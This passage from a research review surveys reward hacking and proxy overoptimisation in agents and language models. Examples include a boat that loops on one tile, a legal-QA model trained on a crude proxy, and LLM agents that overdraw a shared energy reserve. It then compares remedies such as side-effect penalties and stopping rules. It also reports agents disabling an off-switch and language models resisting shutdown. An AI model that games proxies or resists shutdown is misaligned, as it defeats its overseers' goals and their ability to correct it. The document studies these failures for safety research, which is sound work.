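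Çağatan and Zhao stress the persistent gap between the two rewards. But hidden reward also rose with training in these larger models, so the agents showed regret relative to the safe policy rather than a fall in true return. At the smallest sizes, hidden reward stayed near zero.

In the boat race, the trained models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, which rewards the boat each time it enters in the right direction. Their observed reward levelled off at about 22, and their hidden reward was near 0. The reasoning model that completed laps earned an observed reward of 24, so stepping on and off the tile earned no more proxy reward than racing properly. The trained models found the loop first, and GRPO could not reinforce laps that no attempt in the group had completed. On the slip road, by contrast, stopping the car did earn more proxy reward than merging.

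### Overoptimised reward models

When developers train a language model on human judgements, nobody can calculate the true reward. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the proxies. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With larger proxies, or proxies trained on more labels, the language model could be optimised further before the large model's score fell.

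Researchers have since found similar overoptimisation in methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which fits a language model to human preferences without a separate reward model. Many developers now also reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Wang and colleagues point out that these rewards are narrow too, because a model can earn them by guessing the answer and inventing the reasoning.

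Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested a much cruder proxy. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 after standardising each feature. Whether the answer was correct had no effect on the reward. The table gives the results on 320 questions not used in training.

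| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90% | 10.9% |
| Answered correctly | 50% | 7.2% |
| Correct when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model had mostly stopped answering. It had to write its answer on the last line, within a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but the proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, and the limit often cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate these explanations, but they haven't done so.

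The higher accuracy among the remaining answers is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because there were only about 35 of them. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54 per cent to one correct answer out of five.

How bad the result looks also depends on which true reward one uses. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By that measure, the figures in the table amount to a drop from 0.10 to about 0.035. The training curve for true reward stays almost flat because the share of wrong answers fell nearly as much as the share of correct ones, which fell by 43 percentage points. A client who needs an answer would care about the drop in correct answers, while one who would act on a wrong answer might prefer the reward that penalizes wrong answers.

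Developers would quickly notice a model that stops answering questions, but Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like such a complete collapse. More often, the model learns to look good to the evaluator without doing what people wanted. A proxy this crude can't show how easily developers would miss that behavior.

### A shared reserve that refills

The woodcutting agent in an earlier example had no direct reason to maintain the footpaths, but it needed them to haul timber. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies language models in a similar position. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user with its own solar surplus and battery. Each copy has to keep its user's supply running and can draw on a shared energy reserve. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce the group's future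 capacity, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate.

The reserve holds at most 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts at 30. It refills by

r × S × (1 − S/60)

in each round, where S is the amount stored and r is the refill rate. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full. After using its own surplus, each agent still needs 2.75 kWh a round, or 11 kWh for the group. The researchers kept this demand fixed and changed r, so that the fastest possible refill ranged from 13.75 kWh a round down to 9.17.

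In a simplified calculation that leaves out battery wear and voluntary contributions, the first-round shortage at the lowest refill rate is only 1.83 kWh. If all four agents keep drawing their full need, the shortage grows because the reserve refills more slowly as it falls. The reserve is down to 19.7 kWh after five rounds and empty in the tenth. The agents could keep it at 30 kWh indefinitely by each using about 0.46 kWh less per round.

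Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in six conditions, including one with faster refilling and one with more reasoning effort. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds in every condition, 180 in total. All three models kept the average reserve at or above its most productive level when refilling could meet demand, but overused the reserve when it couldn't. At the lowest refill rate, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents later needed more electricity from the grid, and the reserve lost storage capacity.

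The researchers compared these runs with policies calculated for agents whose objective includes only their own supply. The table gives the average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level, as a fraction of that level.

| Demand divided by fastest refill | Language models | Self-interested agents, γ = 0.90 | Self-interested agents, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
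| 1.2 | 0.39 to 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

A selfish agent with enough patience would therefore have preserved the reserve, so omitting it from the objective doesn't by itself explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers. The match with γ = 0.90 supports this description of the outcome but doesn't show that the models discount the future. They may have misjudged how quickly the reserve would shrink. Each agent saw only the present state, had no record of what the others had drawn, and couldn't communicate with them. A person in the same position might also have drawn too much.

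The calculated policies are also approximate. They use constant fractions for contributions, cuts in demand and requests, and they count costs over an unlimited future, while the runs lasted 24 rounds.

### Levels that should stay in a range

Some attributes, such as body temperature, are harmful at both extremes. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, test whether language models can keep such levels in range and balance several needs over 100 steps. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs per model in each of four tasks:

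- harvesting a food supply that regrows;
- keeping one level near a target despite random changes;
- keeping two levels near their targets;
- dividing ten units a step between two goals with diminishing returns.

The reward in *BioBlue*'s tasks is correctly specified. The models receive a separate score for every objective at each step, and the highest-scoring actions are the ones the designers want. *BioBlue* therefore tests whether an agent will follow an objective that already includes everything important.

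In the two-level task, a model gains 1 point for each unit it consumes. When a level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of difference. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly, then consumed more and more of the second resource. The penalties below follow from the scoring formula.

| Step | Second resource consumed (reward) | Level above target | Penalty |
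|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 3,090 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 10,380 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 109,840 |

The model can't lower a level itself, so only random changes can bring it down. In the published extracts, no random change lowers a level by more than 7, so even if every step lowered it by that much, the last value would take over 1,500 steps to correct. In another run, the same model kept both levels near their targets for 41 steps before it started to drive one upwards, so a 40-step test would have missed the failure.

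The fourth task has the same structure as the clinic's budget, with logarithmic returns to each goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first but put all ten into the first goal from step 11 onward. At the final step, those ten units earned 0.94 but would have earned 6.3 in the second goal, and the model also incurred a penalty of 460 for the imbalance between the two totals. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in a version of the task that included a hint.

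One harvesting run failed through underuse rather than overuse. GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, even after the supply had reached its maximum of 20. By the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the supply. Taking everything each time would have left one potato to harvest at each later step. The model avoided that collapse but wasted much of what was available.

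Pihlakas and Kuriakose think models may default to maximising a single quantity, perhaps because training adds rewards linearly. They also suggest that models copy patterns from their own earlier actions. Copying would explain the runaway consumption at least as well, because the amounts often rise by exactly five from one step to the next, as in 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. It would also explain the rotation of 2, 3 and 4, which doesn't maximise anything.

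The study doesn't establish how common any of these failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reviewed the logs by hand and published selected extracts without overall failure rates, and they report that some runs succeeded throughout. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so the results are limited evidence of whether newer models would fail in the same way.

### What the designs leave open

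Researchers often choose proxies because they expect them to fail. Sahoo and Shenk deliberately left correctness out of their proxy, and the gridworlds are designed to separate observed reward from hidden reward. Such proxies help researchers study how a failure develops, but their failure rates, like those for Karwowski and colleagues' random rewards, don't carry over to the proxies developers use in practice. Pan and colleagues' results are more informative because they include the four proxies that did no harm.

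The "true" reward in these simulations is also a simplification. In the pandemic simulator, the designers had to choose how to weigh political damage against illness, and with different weights, a proxy that counts as harmful could count as harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's large reward model is also imperfect, so a language model could score well on it and still give answers that people dislike.

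A high true reward can come from a misunderstanding. In one gridworld, which tests whether an agent allows people to shut it down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.3. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the model mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it. It would have scored just as high if it had understood the tile and accepted interruption.

The training algorithm can affect the results as much as the reward does. The boat-racing models trained with GRPO never discovered the laps that would have earned at least as much proxy reward as the behavior they learned, but an algorithm that explored more widely might have found them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton obtained differently shaped curves when they trained the language model and when they picked the best-scoring of many answers, although both methods used the same proxies. Developers who switch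 algorithms therefore need to retest a proxy that looked safe under the previous one.

Simulations also need repeated runs. In a game where the agent must avoid water, one run with a 14-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum score, but others didn't. Çağatan and Zhao had only three runs at that size, so they are cautious about crediting the larger model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat each run as a single observation because its four agents draw on one reserve for 24 rounds and affect each other. Counting every decision separately would have turned ten observations into 960 and made the results look far more certain than they are.

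## Changes to the agent or the objective that limit the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's harm theorems assume that the agent is free to change the attributes its proxy omits, that the proxy never changes, and that the agent optimises it as far as possible. Dropping any one of these assumptions can prevent the harm. But each remedy requires certain knowledge, and designers often choose an incomplete proxy because they lack it.

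### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, where the designer defines the proxy as true utility with those levels filled in. They state in Proposition 2 that the proxy then equals true utility in every state the agent can visit, so the agent can't raise one while lowering the other. A reviewer of their paper called this "more a definition than a theorem", but it does show that omitting an attribute causes no overoptimisation if the agent can't trade that attribute away.

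The restriction can also prevent improvements. If diversity and well-being in the content recommender start at 6 each and revenue and engagement at 1 each, the agent has 26 of the 100 units of resource to spare. It can raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each, which increases true utility from 14 to 19.5. If diversity and well-being start at 7 each instead, the agent has no units to spare, and true utility stays at 16 although 20 is possible.

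The restriction also does not correct wrong weights. If all four levels start at 5 and the proxy weights revenue three times as heavily as engagement, the agent still moves resources from engagement to revenue, and true utility falls from 20 to 18.9.

The agent also has to hold constant a set of attributes that nobody has listed for it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this set is probably large and unknown. Another reviewer objected that the restriction may be undesirable even if an agent could follow it, and gave the example of the growing tree that an agent would have to keep cutting. Keeping things as they are helps only when they would otherwise change for the worse, as on the estate with decaying footpaths, where holding the paths at their starting level takes all the agent's labour and is what the owner wants in the long run.

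### Penalising side effects

A designer can discourage an agent in an MDP from changing the world, and doesn't have to list the world's attributes to do so. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step. The penalty measures how far the current state is from a *baseline* state. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible changes, which would prevent a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a suitable penalty, the robot breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large, but walks around a vase because knocking it over would save only a moment.

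An obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder it has become to reach all the other states:

penalty = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(present state, x), 0)

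Here R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can certainly reach x from s and 0 if it can't. With discounting, R is lower for states that take longer to reach.

A hypothetical room with four vases has 16 possible combinations of broken and unbroken vases. Breaking one vase makes half of these combinations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all four raises it to 0.94, because each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps using human feedback, but this would bring back part of the problem of specifying what people want.

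*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best discounted return under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The agent's reward is the proxy reward minus λ times this penalty. The penalty is first divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, do nothing) so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

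The village well shows how an uninformative auxiliary reward can help. Suppose that doing nothing keeps a full well full and refills a low one, and that the only auxiliary reward is 1 each morning the well is low, the opposite of what the villagers want. Pumping hard from a full well raises the best achievable auxiliary return from 8.1 to 9, which counts as a change even though it is an increase. Gentle pumping leaves that return unchanged. With the stronger pump and γ = 0.9, constant hard pumping incurs a total penalty of about λ. Its proxy return is 82, compared with 60 for gentle pumping, so the agent pumps gently if λ is above about 22. Neither the proxy nor the auxiliary reward includes a term for a running stream.

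### Choosing the baseline

A side-effect penalty can itself cause harm if the baseline is badly chosen. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on small grids.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present state with | Behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Rescuing a vase from the belt for a reward, then putting it back to break |
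| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interferes with changes it didn't cause, as it would with the growing tree. With the inaction baseline, an agent that has rescued a vase is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, because it would otherwise have broken, and the agent can end the penalty by letting it break after all. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized only once for each action, when it acts. The comparison then has to include later steps, since a vase placed on a moving belt may not break until several steps later.

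In the experiments, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties avoided both faults when combined with the stepwise baseline. But Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden performance score to choose the strength of each penalty, and a designer wouldn't have that score.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, scoring the side effect with a penalty of −2 that the agent didn't observe. An ordinary learning agent failed three tests. The planning agent with attainable utility preservation passed all five, and in one test a simpler version needed as few as five random auxiliary rewards. In the test where the agent could disable its off-switch, a version that penalised only decreases in attainable utility failed, because avoiding shutdown makes other goals easier to achieve. Penalising all changes discouraged the agent from disabling the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues note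 that it can also hinder desirable changes.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it leads to harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, the estate's paths decay by a fifth whether the agent cuts firewood or does nothing, so neglecting them incurs no penalty. Upkeep changes the state, so a penalty on all changes would discourage it.

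Choosing λ is also difficult. In Turner and colleagues' tests, agents never completed the task when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and so made every auxiliary goal unreachable. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use with conformal methods, which are statistical procedures that can guarantee an error rate from limited data. It obtains guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though these presumably depend on someone recognising those outcomes when they happen.

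### Revising the proxy as the state changes

Designers often revise objectives after seeing the results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of this process, the principal looks at the state at regular intervals and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches the agent off.

Proposition 3 states that, without further assumptions, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero. The proof uses an agent that raises a counted attribute at a tiny rate ε while lowering an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. The proxy rises, but for small enough ε the principal loses utility before she can react. A recommender that behaved this way would destroy diversity while barely increasing revenue.

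Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore restrict the agent to *efficient* moves. A move is efficient if no other feasible move scores at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. The agent may still take resources from attributes the proxy omits, but it can't waste them.

By Theorem 3, the proxy should then include the J attributes with the highest sensitivity (the true utility gained per unit of resource), where J is the number of attributes the proxy can hold. If these attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest, every sufficiently small efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

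1. An efficient agent never raises an omitted attribute, since this would add nothing to the proxy.
2. Whatever it takes from omitted attributes therefore goes to counted ones.
3. Each unit of resource adds more true utility in its new use than it did in its old one.
4. Sensitivities change along the way, but over a short distance this effect is too small to cancel the gain.

(The published proof treats the counted attributes as if none of them fell. If one does fall, efficiency ensures that its resources go to another counted attribute that is at least as sensitive.)

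Proposition 4 guarantees that true utility keeps rising if the principal updates the ranking at each inspection and the agent moves slowly enough to stay within the safe distance between inspections. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen well short of the best state.

Suppose the recommender's proxy can count only two attributes, and the four levels are 3, 3, 3 and 8.54. The three low attributes are equally sensitive. Whichever two attributes the designer counts, the proxy will leave out at least one low attribute. The agent might take resources from that attribute instead of the high one, and true utility would fall.

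Proposition 5 avoids this by combining revision with the earlier restriction. The proxy counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed. The table applies this rule to the same example. The agent finishes optimising each proxy before the designer chooses the next pair.

| Round | Attribute levels | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3, 3, 8.54 | 17.54 |
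| 1 | 6.40, 3, 3, 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 3, 6.40 | 19.40 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

The proxy never counts more than two attributes, yet the agent reaches the best state. In general, true utility can't fall from one round to the next and has a maximum, so it converges. At the limit, all sensitivities must be equal, because otherwise another trade would raise true utility. Since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility is concave and the constraint convex, a state that uses the whole resource and has equal sensitivities is the best one. Their proof doesn't account for lower bounds on the attributes. If the least sensitive attribute is already at its lower bound, the agent can't take anything from it, and the process may stall.

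The main objection is that ranking attributes by sensitivity requires the true utility function. The reviewer who raised the growing tree pointed out that a principal who knew this function could use it as the objective. The ranking also requires the constraint function, which describes how attributes trade off. Neth adds that different attributes matter most in different states, so the principal would have to be able to measure all of them, and people often use a proxy because measurement is difficult.

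This objection is somewhat overstated. If the agent takes small steps, the principal only needs to know which attribute is currently most neglected and which has the most to spare. People may be able to judge this without knowing their whole utility function, but they still can't rank an attribute that nobody has noticed.

### Repairing a proxy from preferences

People may recognise a bad outcome without being able to say which attribute is missing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, uses such judgements to correct a proxy. The method starts with the designer's proxy reward and a reference policy, such as existing practice, and repeats four steps:

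1. train an agent on the current reward;
2. record its behaviour and that of the reference policy;
3. ask a person which of two recorded runs she prefers;
4. fit a correction to the proxy that explains her choices.

A person's preference for one run over another could mean that the proxy reward is too low for the preferred run or too high for the rejected one. The method favours the second explanation, because many known cases of reward hacking involve overrated behaviour. It therefore keeps the correction small where the proxy ranks the runs as the person does, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the rejected run. It relaxes these restrictions over time in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

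In the well example, the villagers would compare constant hard pumping with gentle pumping and choose gentle pumping. Suppose the method responds by subtracting 2.5 from the reward for each day of pumping from a low well. The corrected return of constant hard pumping then falls from 82 to 59.5, just below the 60 for gentle pumping, so the agent switches to gentle pumping. Nobody has to mention the stream, but the villagers must be able to see it when they compare the two runs.

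The method compares complete runs, which must also last long enough for the harm to appear. On the estate, cutting firewood earns the owner 15.2 over three years and upkeep earns 15, but over four years the totals are 18.8 and 20. An owner who judged three-year runs only by what happened during them would therefore wrongly prefer cutting firewood.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret of one variant grows at most in proportion to √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret therefore tends to zero, whereas it may not under a fixed wrong objective. The proof assumes that true return is a weighted sum of known features, so it covers unknown weights but not an attribute that those features fail to reflect. The proof also requires a form of exploration that was too difficult to compute in the experiments.

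Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, for the version they tested, that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on each run's regret, which they call a strong assumption.

They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and on a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. It matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. The improvement was largest in the early rounds, except in the traffic simulator, where one such method did equally well. The repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy in all four environments, but in the diabetes simulator, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

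The preferences came from a simulated person whose choices depended on the true reward, with some random error. A real person comparing pandemic policies might overlook a drawback that the simulated one always counted.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can also leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far the agent departs from a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, takes this approach. It defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy with the result that true return falls below the reference policy's.

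This definition fits the way designers choose proxies. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. The correlation fails only when an agent discovers it can raise the average by stopping on the slip road, which ordinary drivers rarely do. The definition also excludes a reward that was never a reasonable proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true return over the reference policy:

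true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards under the reference policy. The χ² divergence measures how much more often the agent visits certain states and actions than the reference policy does.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
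2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of this error above √χ².
3. Subtracting the largest possible contribution of the error from the proxy gain, and dividing by r, leaves the least possible true gain.

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain is 0.63 standard deviations at χ² = 1 and 0.14 at χ² = 4. When χ² exceeds about 5.3, the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

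A designer who knows r can calculate the bound, and if it is positive, true return must have risen. The result doesn't guarantee that a penalty will produce an improvement, because an agent can always copy the reference policy and gain nothing.

The choice of divergence matters because the χ² divergence grows much faster than the Kullback–Leibler divergence when the agent takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the reference policy takes an action in 1 per cent of its steps and the agent takes it in every step, χ² is 99 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 4.6. If the reference policy takes it in only 0.01 per cent of its steps, the figures are 9,999 and 9.2. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a language model that occasionally produces an absurdly overrated answer has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

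Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that policies reach, rather than only the actions they choose. In the diabetes simulator, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its actions look almost the same, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

The next table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

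| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
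| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy, and optimising it with the χ² penalty did better. The χ² penalty closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic simulator. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. They report that the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the alternatives, so a designer's guess at the strength matters less.

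The method depends heavily on the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested similar penalties with weaker reference policies and found that repairing the proxy worked better.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", a remedy that requires less knowledge. The principal builds the best proxy she can and lets the agent optimise it. She has to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but she doesn't have to measure it. If it starts to fall, she stops the agent, looks for a better proxy and tries again.

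This procedure is meant to keep the loss small. It may never reach the best state, and it can leave the principal worse off if true utility falls from the start. Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops optimization before the true reward falls, but it requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Neth's rule doesn't need such a bound, but the principal can respond only after suffering some of the harm.

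That works at the estate if the owner watches closely. In the first year of cutting, her reward rises from 5 to 6 because she gets firewood while the paths are still good. In the second year it falls back to 5. If she stops the agent then, the two years of neglect reduce her total reward by 8, including the losses while the paths recover. If she inspects the estate only once every ten years, the stock will have fallen to 0.54 by the time she sees it. In the version where the paths become permanently impassable below 1, she will be two years too late to prevent that.

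An agent can also do harm too quickly for the owner's checks to catch it in time. Suppose the warehouse agent moves 100 hours a week from maintenance to dispatch, and maintenance can fall far enough for this to continue for a month. True utility starts at −2. An owner who first checks after one week finds it at −3.1, but an owner who waits four weeks finds it at −54.6. The agent in Proposition 3 can do unlimited damage between any two checks, however frequent. Limiting the agent's capability may give the owner more time, but only if it slows the harm as well as the useful work.

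An observer who quickly notices that things are getting worse may still not know why. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile agent might lower true utility while the agent optimizing the proxy is doing good, and stopping the optimizing agent would then be a mistake. Conversely, an unrelated improvement can hide the damage the agent is doing.

Finally, the agent has to let people stop it. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every state. In public policy, the obstacle to stopping may be legal or institutional, since an organisation can be obliged to keep pursuing a target after everyone knows the target is failing.

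### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone has to know | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold omitted attributes fixed | Which attributes matter, and their present levels | A tree that should be allowed to grow |
| Penalise side effects | What would happen if the agent did nothing, and how strong the penalty should be | Footpaths that decay without upkeep |
| Revise the proxy | Which attributes are most and least sensitive at present | A stream that nobody has thought of |
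| Repair the proxy from preferences | Which of two recorded runs is better | Three-year runs on the estate |
| Stay close to a reference policy | A reasonably good policy, and how well the proxy correlates with true reward under it | A village that has never pumped gently |
| Stop when things get worse | Whether true utility is falling, and why | An estate inspected every ten years |

A side-effect penalty or a reference policy can protect the stream even if nobody has noticed that the villagers depend on it. The other remedies require someone to list the stream, rank it or notice its effects.

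This protection can also keep the agent from finding a better policy. Suppose the villagers have always alternated between hard pumping and rest, and the designer uses that as the reference policy. Gentle pumping would raise their true return from 78.9 to 110, but the reference policy never pumps gently, so the χ² penalty for gentle pumping is infinite and the agent keeps alternating.
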